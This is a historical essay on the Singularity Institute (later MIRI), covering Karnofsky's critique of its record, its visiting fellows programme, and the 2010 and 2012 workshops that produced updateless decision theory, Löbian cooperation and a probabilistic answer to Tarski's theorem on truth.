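In February 2011, Karnofsky told Jasen Murray and others that he accepted many of the Institute's premises, including the danger from an unfriendly AI, but could not tell whether it had the right team. He considered an achievement impressive if many people had attempted it and few had succeeded, and he saw little of that kind. The Institute had no patents or commercially viable inventions, and he thought its publications were in philosophy and of doubtful relevance.

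He argued that people with rare insight ought to be able to do something difficult that outsiders could recognize, and that trying would keep them accountable to more than their own intuitions. He did not claim that building a Friendly AI required a patent. He suggested speech recognition or translation software as a harmless place to start.

The Institute's side pointed first to its supporters. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas and had not found one. A friend of the community had also joined Google's AGI team. They attributed the Institute's thin record to its frequent changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had dropped Flare, a programming language that might have impressed people, after deciding that it solved the wrong problem. They were now trying to publish in academic journals, but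 were less willing to sell inventions because they feared helping others build AGI.

Michael Vassar also planned to prove the Institute's competence with a panel of experts who would make sense of confused subjects such as nutrition. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and thought the Institute exaggerated the danger of publishing. The two sides parted amicably, and the Institute agreed that his view was fair for an outsider.

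The fellows programme had given the Institute little to answer him with, because most of what people did in the house produced nothing an outsider could check.

In a long LessWrong post on 11 May 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. He still saw too little proof of unusual ability, and he thought the staff trusted their own rationality more than their record justified. He also disputed part of the Institute's theory, arguing that developers might build a powerful AI as a tool that only answers questions and never acts by itself. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the executive director, replied that most of the objections were either correct, especially about the Institute's past competence, or mistaken for reasons that the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. Yudkowsky wrote a separate reply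 to the argument about tools.

### Did the programme pay for itself?

In 2011, the Institute's side told Karnofsky that the fellows programme had almost paid for itself in donations. The tax filings do not show whether this was true. *SIAI—An Examination* covers the filings for 2002 to 2009, which put the costs of the fellows and the Summit in the same category, and asks the Institute to itemize its programmes in future. The filings for 2010, the first full year in which fellows came and went, were not yet available when it was written.

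According to rough figures that the Institute gave Karnofsky, it had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. The remaining $250,000 to $450,000 probably included income from the Summit. To cover the $180,000 that a year of the programme would have cost, fellows and people who gave because of them would have had to supply at least 40% of that remainder, and perhaps more than 70%. The share would be lower if the programme had cost less in its earlier months.

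Some fellows did give a lot. Jonsson and Nelson were two of the five sponsors who put up the $100,000 for the 2010 challenge. If the five gave equally, which nobody reported, the two men together gave $40,000. In the summer of 2011 Blume was one of about twenty sponsors behind a $125,000 matching fund. The programme also attracted money from people who never stayed in the house. One such donor, who wrote the examination, had become interested in the Institute partly by reading about the visiting fellows, and decided to give more than first pledged.

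The claim could therefore be true, but only if the count includes most of the money from people like Nelson, who had worked on The Uncertain Future before the fellows programme began and might have given anyway.

Amy Willey, an intern who started in September 2009, discovered two months later that someone had been embezzling from the Institute. The theft cost the Institute $118,803 that year, enough to run the fellows programme for almost eight months. The Institute hired Willey in December as chief compliance officer.

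### Where they went

Author lists, credits and personal accounts give the names of the following interns and fellows, along with the man who later ran the programme.

| Name | Part in the programmes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Rayhawk | Worked on The Uncertain Future from 2008 | Doing research for the Institute in 2011 |
| Rolf Nelson | Visiting fellow by 2009 | Sponsor of the 2010 challenge |
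| Thomas McCabe | Visiting fellow by 2009 | In Yale's mathematics department in December 2009 |
| Peter de Blanc | Visiting fellow in 2009 | Research fellow at the Institute by 2011 |
| Henrik Jonsson | Summer 2009 | Sponsor of the 2010 challenge |
| Nick Tarleton | Summer 2009 | Co-wrote a paper with Shulman |
| Mike Blume | Summer 2009 to 2010 | Sponsor of the 2011 matching fund |
| Amy Willey | Intern from September 2009 | Chief operating officer from April 2010; left around the end of 2012 |
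| Kaj Sotala | Spring 2010 | Wrote on the risks of advanced AI |
| Jasen Murray | Ran the programme by early 2011 | Ran the Rationality Boot Camp |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Intern from April 2011 | Executive director from November 2011 to 2015 |

At most seven of these people can have belonged to the group of fifteen in the summer of 2009, even counting Rayhawk, whose status that year is unclear. At least eight of the fifteen are therefore unnamed here. There is no reliable total for the people who came later. The named people are mostly those who published something, gave money or got a job, so any retention rate calculated from the table would be far too high.

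Sotala is the clearest case of a fellow who went on to study AI risk. He and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later wrote a long survey of possible responses to the danger from AGI. De Blanc and Rayhawk came closest to being research recruits. By February 2011 they had been surveying the literature on AGI and were preparing demonstrations for that year's AGI conference at Google. Neither was still a full-time researcher at the Institute at the end of 2013. Other fellows, including komponisto, had never intended to do this kind of work.

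The two interns who rose furthest became managers. Willey ran the Institute's operations and produced its last three Summits, and later organized some of the EA Global conferences for people interested in effective charity. Muehlhauser went from intern to executive director in about seven months. Timelines credits him with making the Institute more professional and improving its reputation among donors. Under him, the Institute gave up most of its outreach to concentrate on mathematics. He left in 2015 to work for GiveWell.

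## The decision theory workshop of March 2010

In March 2010, while it was hosting visiting fellows in Santa Clara, the Institute held a workshop on how an AI should choose what to do. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky, Salamon, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong and Gary Drescher attended, and about a dozen others joined some of the discussions. These others included Henrik Jonsson, a fellow from the summer before, and Steve Rayhawk.

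Three of the five main participants had already proposed decision theories. Yudkowsky had worked his out by about 2005 but wrote up little of it before 2009. Dai published his on LessWrong on 13 August 2009 because he saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon. A week later Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* had come out in 2006, proposed another in a comment there, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The Institute could therefore judge these guests by their work on the workshop's topic, which it could rarely do with fellows.

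Dai explained in December 2009 that the Institute cared about decision theory because nobody could hope to prove that an AI was Friendly without a well-defined decision theory for it. His own interest was mainly philosophical. He had started by wondering how probability should work for someone who has several copies, and had concluded that probabilities only have meaning within a decision theory. He also complained that Yudkowsky had published enough to give readers ideas but too little for them to find a flaw, a problem that a meeting could get around.

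### Newcomb's problem

Much of the field goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) uses a version in which a being called the Predictor offers a player two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The Predictor put $1 million in box B if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the player to take both. It has correctly predicted the choices of all thousand people it has played before. It has now gone, so the player can no longer affect what is in box B.

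| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, the player should choose the action with the best effects. Suppose the player thinks box B is full with probability *q*. Taking only box B is worth *q* × $1,000,000 on average. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so the player should take both.

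But people who follow this advice end up with less money. If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only box B get an average of $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000), while players who take both get an average of $11,000 ($1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000). Taking one box pays better on average as long as the Predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Evidential decision theory, the main rival, recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will go. It takes only box B, but it can give the wrong answer in other problems. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people want to chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, against 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both groups, but an evidential reasoner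 may refuse it because choosing to chew suggests having the gene. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would take only box B and chew the gum.

He had another reason to want one for an AI that could rewrite itself. A causal reasoner that could bind itself before the Predictor examined it would resolve to take only box B, because the resolution would cause the Predictor to put the million there. An AI with access to its own code could bind itself by changing how it makes decisions. If its designers had proved something about its original decision procedure, the proof might then no longer apply to the AI.

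Many philosophers still take both boxes, as Nozick did. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* uses a version of the puzzle with two transparent boxes to criticize a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Schwarz agrees that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, but still considers them irrational, because taking both guarantees $1,000 more. An AI designer can partly avoid this dispute, because even causal decision theory recommends building an AI that takes one box if the Predictor has not yet examined it.

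### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky's answer, timeless decision theory, starts from the fact that the same calculation gives the same result wherever someone runs it. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post of August 2009, he imagined calculators on Mars and Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on one knows what the other shows, although no signal has passed between them. A decision is also the result of a calculation, and a good enough predictor must have run that calculation or one that reliably agrees with it.

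Under the theory, an agent should therefore choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The agent draws a diagram of causes and effects that includes the result of its own decision calculation, then works out what would follow from each possible result. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from that result to both the agent's action and the Predictor's forecast. "One box" leads to $1 million and "both boxes" to $1,000, so the agent takes one box. In the gum problem, no arrow runs from the decision to the gene, so the agent chews the gum.

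Dai's theory, which LessWrong readers came to call updateless decision theory, treats the AI as a program that receives an input, everything it remembers and observes, and returns an output. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he proposed that the AI consider every world it cares about, find each place where something runs its program on that input, and work out how these worlds would go for each output the program might return. The AI weighs the worlds by the probabilities it held at the start and, unlike an ordinary reasoner, does not revise them in light of the input.

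The two theories give different answers to counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, had introduced in March 2009. In Dai's version, an AI has $100 and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives the AI $10,000, but only if the AI would have paid the predictor $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks the AI for the $100.

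A timeless agent takes the result of the toss as settled. Paying would cost it $100 and gain it nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent still gives tails its original probability. An agent that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses has $100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays, even though it knows it has lost the toss. The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between people at MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the timeless agent's refusal to pay as the reason updateless theories replaced timeless decision theory.

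It is debatable whether the agent should pay for a prize that it already knows it will never get. The case for paying is that an agent that could choose its policy before the toss would choose to pay, which is the same reasoning as in Newcomb's problem.

Dai corrected a fault in his theory in February 2010, a month before the workshop. The first version chose an output only for the input it had received. Suppose one copy of an AI receives input 1 and another receives input 2, and they win only if their outputs differ. Each can reason that the other thinks exactly as it does, but this does not tell it which output to give. The corrected version chooses a complete policy, such as "A for input 1, B for input 2", and both copies follow it.

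The central ideas existed before the March workshop, though both theories had large gaps. Neither included a method for handling logical uncertainty, uncertainty about mathematical facts that are already determined but not yet worked out. Dai assumed that the AI had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the consequences of its choices. Yudkowsky could not say in general how to draw his diagram when calculations depended on one another in complicated ways.

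### The mailing list

The workshop led to a private mailing list, where some participants and others continued the discussion. In April 2010 Drescher posted a problem to the list called "agent simulates predictor", in which the player has more computing power than the Predictor and can work out the Predictor's forecast. The player then regards the contents of box B as known and takes both boxes. The Predictor can foresee this without simulating the player in detail, so it leaves box B empty, and the player misses out on a million dollars because of its extra computing power.

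The list's ideas were slow to reach the public. Vladimir Slepnev, one of its most productive members, published Drescher's problem on LessWrong in May 2011, over a year later. Dai proposed another revision of his theory to the list in 2011, and Slepnev described the idea publicly in September 2013.

Slepnev's own work appeared sooner. He emailed the list a way of turning updateless decision theory into a program, copied the email into a LessWrong comment, and in August 2010 expanded it into a post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. He wrote Newcomb's problem as a short program that calls the player's program and calculates the winnings. The player's program can read the code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if I choose this action, I will win this much", then takes the action with the largest proven prize. It easily proves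 that taking one box wins $1,000,000 and taking both wins $1,000, so it takes one.

In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So if the player could prove that it would not take both boxes, it could also prove that taking both would win it a billion dollars. It would then take both, contradicting what it had just proved. As long as the rules of arithmetic are consistent, it can't find such a proof before it acts. Slepnev credited Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky with the ideas he had built on, and admitted that the program was completely impractical. The method also failed when one agent tried to reason in this way about another.

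### Programs that prove they will cooperate

Slepnev was working on that second difficulty the same summer, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two causal reasoners end up with 1 point each.

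Timeless decision theory was supposed to let similar agents cooperate, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post had found a case in which it does worse than causal decision theory. Suppose timeless programs assign equal probability to playing one another and to playing a causal program. Cooperating would get them an average of 2.5 points and defecting would get them 1, so they cooperate. The causal program defects against them and gets 6 points, while a timeless program in its place would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that the case fell under one of the open problems he had listed.

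Slepnev allowed the programs to read each other's code. His 2012 draft, *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, describes the simplest solution, a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and no opponent can exploit it. But it defects against a program that differs only in a programmer's comment.

His better solution was a program that searches for a proof that it and its opponent will make the same move, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, rather than waiting forever or giving up and defecting, because of Löb's theorem. Under this result in mathematical logic, a formal theory that proves "if this statement is provable, it is true" also proves the statement itself.

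If there is a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both will find a proof that they make the same move, and so both will cooperate. The formal theory can prove this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves a statement is true if provable also proves the statement itself, so the theory proves that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program finds no proof and defects. Since real programs can't search forever, Slepnev needed a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

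Slepnev first posted the idea as a puzzle, *AI cooperation in practice*, and warned that his proof might be wrong because he had "only studied the subject for the last four days". Nesov asked him to put the proofs on the site's wiki, and other readers checked them. The strategy he was trying to formalize came from Yudkowsky, but nobody at the Institute had set him the task or supervised him. If an application had asked for his record in mathematical logic, he would have had very little to show.

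Working this way also had drawbacks. In 2012 Slepnev discovered that economists and computer scientists had for years been studying programs that read each other's code. *AI cooperation is already studied in academia* lists three papers, the earliest by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Slepnev and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who searched at his request, had both looked for such work before but used the wrong keywords. As far as Slepnev could tell, the use of Löb's theorem was still new, but the experience gave him "a new appreciation of academia".

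Researchers are still developing the field, though now mostly by other methods. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prefer programs that run their opponents' code, which they consider more practical than searching for proofs. The host of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, recalls in the episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) a tournament in which many entrants simply checked their opponent's code for a string of characters that meant it would cooperate.

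### The people the Institute did not hire

MIRI says that the list produced much of the progress on these theories between 2010 and the end of 2013, but mostly through people who did not work for MIRI, such as Dai, Slepnev, Armstrong and Nesov. The workshop failed as a way of filling jobs. When MIRI (2013) announced the participants in its September workshop on decision theory, Dai and Drescher were still independent and Slepnev worked at Google. All three were still at the collaborating stage of the hiring funnel.

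This probably slowed the work down. Slepnev's 2012 draft was meant to become an academic paper, but he admitted he had no clue about academic writing, and the space for the proof of his limited version of Löb's theorem was still blank. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues developed the idea into what they called modal agents and published it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Slepnev was not among the six authors. A salaried researcher might have finished sooner, although Yudkowsky, who had a salary, took about five years to write up timeless decision theory.

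The Institute may also have been unable to hire these people. Dai had said he could work on whatever interested him without outside funding. He later mostly stopped working on decision theory because he thought it helped people build unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI, and a job offer would not have resolved that concern. Slepnev's employer could easily pay more than the $2,400 a month the Institute had budgeted for a skilled researcher in 2009. The Institute did support some research associates who worked mainly on decision theory, which was a looser arrangement than employment.

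As an attempt to build a field, the workshop looks much better. The mailing list's members did not need housing, and they did more to develop updateless decision theory than the visiting fellows who were trying to formalize it in the winter of 2010–11. MIRI counted three "somewhat technical" papers, all by Peter de Blanc or Daniel Dewey, and some philosophical writing on timeless decision theory as its own published technical work on Friendly AI from 2000 to 2012. It left out most of the work on updateless decision theory because MIRI had only "enabled" that work. Armstrong took the theory to Oxford, where he worked, and his *Anthropic Decision Theory* applies it to puzzles about what people can infer from their own existence.

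The workshop was only partly responsible for this. Dai had published his theory and corrected its main fault before the workshop, and Slepnev posted his puzzle about cooperation publicly on LessWrong. Most of these people were already known through the site. The workshop and the list gave them a reason to keep working together, at least for a while. Timelines Wiki's summary of the field lists "more progress" for 2010 to 2012, then "stagnation?" for 2012.

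## The workshop of November 2012: four people and a result about truth

In November 2012 the Institute brought four people together at its Berkeley headquarters to spend a week on a single mathematical problem. They were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. According to MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter*, the Institute mostly wanted to test its ideas about team size and whether the problem was tractable, and saw only a small chance of a bigger success.

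All three visitors already had some connection with the Institute, which did not open its workshops to public applications until June 2013. Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on Friendly AI in the 2000s, and according to MIRI, they spent part of their time in the summer of 2009 on the same problem. Christiano was a research associate of the Institute by October 2013 at the latest. Bárász was one of eight donors who together put up $115,000 in the winter of 2012–13 to match other donations. Another was Mike Blume, who had looked after the computers in the visiting fellows' house.

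The newsletter dates the workshop to 11–17 November, but MIRI's later lists give the 18th as the last day. The later date probably reflects an extra day of work, as Yudkowsky recalled that, a day after they were supposed to finish, the group found something that looked like it might work.

### Trusting a successor

An AI that improves itself will at some point have to decide whether to hand over to a new version. The Institute wanted to know how the AI could do this without putting its goals at risk. Researchers studied the question in a very simple setting, where an AI takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. The AI reasons in a formal theory T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. It is considering a successor that is faster but otherwise the same, so the successor also reasons in T and acts only on proof.

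A person would probably approve the successor at once. Mathematicians who trust arithmetic also trust a colleague's valid proofs in arithmetic, including ones they have not seen. But the AI needs a proof, and the obvious one goes like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
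3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

Step 1 follows from the successor's code, but step 2 is hard. The AI can't avoid step 2 by checking the successor's actions one at a time, because it doesn't know what a more capable successor will think of. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in making it a basic requirement that a useful theory of trust work even when the AI can't predict what its successor will do. The AI therefore has to prove step 2 for every action the successor might take, and to prove it in T, the only theory it has.

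Löb's theorem, the result behind Slepnev's cooperating programs, rules this out. The logician Martin Löb published it in 1955, and it applies to any theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. So the AI can establish step 2 for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe, which means the AI cannot trust the successor's proofs in general.

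The proof of the theorem is short. Suppose that T proves "if S is provable, then S". We can construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S". If T proves L, the proof can be checked within T, so T also proves that L is provable, and therefore proves S. T is strong enough to carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable". Combined with the starting assumption, this gives "if L is provable, then S". This is L itself, so T proves L and therefore S.

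No consistent theory can prove "if I prove this statement, it is true" for every statement. It would have to prove this for the statement 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) draws the same conclusion about systems that try to verify all of their own reasoning.

The AI could use a stronger theory than its successor. If it adds to T an axiom that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T. That successor can then approve only a successor with a theory weaker than T, and so on. Each generation has to trust less mathematics than the one before, even though the machines are supposed to be getting better. LessWrong's entry on *Tiling Agents*, agents that reproduce their own design like tiles on a floor, calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle.

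### Tarski and the liar

The group approached the obstacle through a related problem about truth. An AI can state in a single sentence that everything it proves is true only if it can express "true" in its own language, which Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s to be impossible.

His argument makes the ancient liar paradox precise. Logicians give each sentence a code number, so that a theory about numbers can also make statements about sentences. Suppose the theory's language contains a formula, True, which holds for a sentence's number exactly when the sentence is true. Then one can write a sentence that means "this sentence is not True". That sentence would be true exactly when it is not true, so no such formula can exist. Banning sentences that refer to themselves doesn't help, because, as *Infinitesimally False* explains, most formal systems that mathematicians care about can construct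 them out of ordinary arithmetic.

Tarski concluded that truth for a language can be defined only in an essentially stronger language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*. Set theory can define truth for arithmetic, for example, but not for set theory. This doesn't help an AI that has to use its own language to judge a successor, and it leads to the same kind of hierarchy as Löb's theorem.

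Another standard response is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. The workshop's paper objected that such a language offers no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many ordinary statements become undefined as well as the paradoxical ones. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the workshop paper's alternative, which is that although a language cannot contain its own definition of truth, it can contain the probabilities that a reasoner gives to its sentences.

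### The reflection principle

The paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, starts with a function P that assigns each sentence a probability. P must be coherent, meaning that every logical truth has probability 1, every contradiction has probability 0, and the probability of any sentence S equals that of "S and R" plus that of "S and not R", for any sentence R. One can picture every world in which the theory's axioms hold as having a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of S is the total weight of the worlds in which S is true. A system is certain of S if it assigns S probability 1.

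The next step is to add a symbol for P to the language, so that the system can also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Nothing yet makes these statements accurate. Nate Soares points out in his *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* that a coherent system could be certain of a sentence and also certain that it was not certain of it.

A system cannot consistently meet the natural requirement that the probability of a sentence lies between two fractions *a* and *b* exactly when the system is certain that it does. The sentence G, "the probability of G is below 1", leads to a contradiction for much the same reason as in Tarski's theorem. If G has a probability below 1, the system must be certain of that and therefore certain of G, so G has probability 1. If G has probability 1, the system is certain that G's probability is below 1, so by the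 requirement it really is below 1.

The paper kept only half of the demand. For every sentence S and all fractions *a* and *b*:

> If *a* < P(S) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(S) < *b*") = 1.

Under the reflection principle, whenever the probability of a statement lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it does. The system can therefore describe its own probabilities to any finite precision, but it need not be certain of their exact values.

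This small allowance is enough to deal with the liar. Let H be the sentence "my probability is below one half", and suppose that the system gives it a probability of 0.4. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that H's probability is between, say, 0.3 and 0.5. It is therefore certain that H is true, so H should have had probability 1. If the system instead gives H a probability of 0.6, it is certain that H's probability is above one half and therefore that H is false, so H should have had probability 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly one half.

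When the system assigns H a probability of one half, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that this value is between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and within every other such interval around one half. But it assigns a probability of only one half to the value being very slightly below one half, which would make H true. That matches the probability it assigns H, so there is no contradiction.

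With this allowance, G, the sentence that broke the stronger demand, has probability 1. Since G states that its own probability is below 1, the system is certain that it is not quite certain of G. It is wrong about this, but by less than any positive fraction. The paper argued that Tarski's result comes, in a sense, from demanding infinite precision.

### Why such probabilities exist

The example covers only one sentence, but the group had to show that a single P could satisfy the principle for every sentence at once, including sentences that refer to one another. They used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which gives conditions under which a process that assigns each point a set of points must assign at least one point a set that contains it.

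The construction starts with any coherent set of probabilities, P, even one that describes itself wrongly. Some statements of the form "the probability of S is between *a* and *b*" are true of P. P is then matched with a collection containing every coherent set of probabilities that assigns probability 1 to all of those statements. The sets in this collection describe P correctly, but they may not describe themselves correctly. The aim is to find a P that belongs to its own collection, because it will then assign probability 1 to the true statements of this form about itself.

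A graph for H shows why there has to be one. The horizontal axis shows the probability that the starting set gives H, and the vertical axis shows the probabilities that members of its gathering can give it. If the starting value is below one half, every member gives H probability 1. If it is above one half, every member gives H probability 0. If it is exactly one half, the list contains only intervals around one half, which leave open whether H is true. Members can then give H any probability from 0 to 1, so the graph has a vertical line joining the two levels. The diagonal line where the two values are equal crosses this vertical line at one half.

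If the list had included exact values, the vertical line would have shrunk to a single point at 0, and the diagonal would have passed through the gap without a crossing. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a crossing in far more complicated cases, with infinitely many sentences, as long as there are no gaps like this and every set is non-empty and includes all mixtures of its members. Soares, who admitted that he did not yet know the topology involved, sketches how the paper checks these conditions.

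The proof does not show how to find the crossing, so MIRI's *Research Workshops* calls the result a "non-constructive" loophole in Tarski's theorem. Nobody could turn the result into a program, and a coherent system would in any case have to be certain of every theorem of its theory, including those whose shortest proofs are too long for any computer to write down.

The reflection principle is true of the system, but the system can't be certain of the whole principle, which is another problem for using it as a basis for self-trust. If the system were certain of it, and also knew that its probabilities were coherent, it could reason about H: "If H's probability is below one half, I am certain that it is, so I am certain of H, and its probability is 1. That is impossible, so H's probability is not below one half, and H is false." It would then give H a probability of 0, when it has to be one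 half. An AI of this kind also could not be certain that a successor of the same design followed the principle. Löb's theorem had caused much the same problem with proofs. The paper left open whether the system could be certain of a weaker principle that was still useful.

In an early March blog post about the workshop's results, MIRI (2013) said only that a similar approach might work around Löb's theorem, and that nobody had explored this yet. It was more confident about a second result, a probabilistic version of set theory in which any property defines a set. In ordinary logic, this leads to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Earlier attempts to avoid the paradox with degrees of truth were incompatible with mathematical induction, but MIRI believed its version would be strong enough for normal mathematics. A month later, it called this an "early-form"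 theory.

### Who contributed what

The central idea was Christiano's. Yudkowsky wrote, in an account that Muehlhauser passed on to supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, that Christiano arrived planning to use a fixed-point theorem. The four then spent the week proving that one version after another could not work or would not help a self-modifying AI. Yudkowsky thought they would have stopped at a batch of impossibility results if they had not been trying to solve this particular problem. They kept going because it seemed like something a rational agent ought to be able to do.

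Christiano might have reached the theorem alone, so the workshop deserves only part of the credit. But three capable people spent a week there looking for flaws in his idea, and a draft paper followed on 22 March 2013.

The week had no quick effect on recruitment. When the same four people met at the seventh workshop in May 2014, Christiano was still at Berkeley and Herreshoff and Bárász were still at Google.

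### What became of the approach

Readers on LessWrong soon found faults in the draft. One noticed that a missing prime mark made the main theorem trivial as printed, though the proof did establish the stronger statement the group had intended. The same reader's deeper objection was that the original language did not define the probabilities. They came from outside it, so the paper might have implicitly brought back Tarski's stronger language.

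Gary Drescher, who had attended the 2010 decision theory workshop, found a problem with agents that use such probabilities to make choices. He imagined an agent choosing between a sure 5 points and a gamble worth 9 points on average. The reflection principle allows the agent to be certain in advance that it will take the 5 points. If it is certain, the principle puts almost no limit on what it expects from the gamble, so it may wrongly expect the gamble to yield fewer than 5 points. Benya Fallenstein had met similar problems and tentatively concluded that the principle was too weak for this purpose.

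Christiano asked whether a formula in the language could define the probabilities and also describe them correctly. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* addresses this question, again using Kakutani's theorem. "Limit-computable" means that a program can approach the right probabilities by revising its guesses forever, though there may never be a way to tell how close the guesses are. This is much closer to a computation than the 2012 result, but still far from something an AI could use to make a decision by a deadline.

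*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that no formula of arithmetic can define probabilities that give 1 to every true sentence about whole numbers. If one could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski showed to be impossible. Any probabilities that a formula does define must therefore leave some true statements of arithmetic uncertain. This seems acceptable, since mathematicians are uncertain about many such statements too.

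*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) finds a similar limit, starting from a deliberately minimal set of axioms for assigning probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. The axioms become inconsistent when we add the plausible rule that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. The proof uses a sentence just like G. The rule might still be true in some interpretation of the axioms. As with the reflection principle, the inconsistency comes from including the rule among the theory's own principles.

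Abram Demski, who attended later MIRI workshops, has kept working on both halves of the problem. *Infinitesimally False*, which he co-wrote, addresses truth using a logic in which sentences can be partly true, so that the liar sentence is exactly half true. In 1994 Greg Restall had shown that a theory of this kind breaks down when it has to handle statements about all numbers. *Infinitesimally False* proposes adding truth values infinitely close to 1 but not equal to it. This blocks Restall's argument, but Demski and his co-author concede that they may only have built another hierarchy, in which each theory can define truth for smaller theories but not for itself.

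*Understanding Trust* credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. This removed an obstacle to such agents trusting their successors, but did not show that they would. Demski and colleagues try to show this for agents that follow Dai's updateless decision theory. They assume that an agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how it decides. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is then an equally good plan in which it behaves the same way without the rewriting, so it never has a positive reason to change its own design.

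That proof works for the corrected version of Dai's theory, in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues admit that this is not very satisfying, because an agent that makes only one decision never has to trust a later one. For Dai's first version, in which the agent makes decisions one by one, they have to assume that it does not fall into traps by failing to coordinate with itself. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and present all their results as sketches. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join the project, Demski said that nobody was funding him to work on it.

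### From outreach to mathematics

The workshop helped turn the Institute into a mathematics organisation, but the move away from outreach had already started. In the middle of 2012, Singularity University, a Californian organisation that runs courses on new technology, offered to buy the Singularity Summit. MIRI later said that it had provisionally decided to cut its outreach when it entered these negotiations, and would have kept running the Summit if they had failed. Singularity University announced the purchase on 6 December, according to Timelines. The Institute had also moved its rationality training into a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In its December newsletter, the Institute asked donors to support a change "from a movement-building phase into a research phase".

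The institute still had to decide what research to do. Its staff spent dozens of hours on the question between January and March 2013 and consulted more than twenty outside advisers. On 13 April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

MIRI argued, in part, that others could now do the outreach better. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were both speaking publicly about the dangers of AI, with the prestige of famous universities. MIRI was not sure that more publicity, or more introductory papers of the kind it could easily buy, would achieve much.

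MIRI did value research on strategy, such as how AI might develop and what people could do about it. Carl Shulman would spend nearly all of 2013 on this, and Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on it. But very few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers found it hard to catch up because few of the ideas were written down clearly. The philosophical side of Friendly AI had a similar problem. MIRI gave the example of how to work out what humanity would want if it knew more, a question MIRI could not yet state precisely. By contrast, a mathematician with the right background could quickly understand the Löbian obstacle and find it interesting without believing that AI was dangerous.

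This argument suited an organisation that had struggled for years to attract researchers. Karnofsky had complained in 2011 and 2012 that outsiders had little to judge the Institute by, and outsiders can check a theorem. MIRI pointed out that several professional mathematicians had commented on the draft within hours of its release, including Timothy Gowers, who has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

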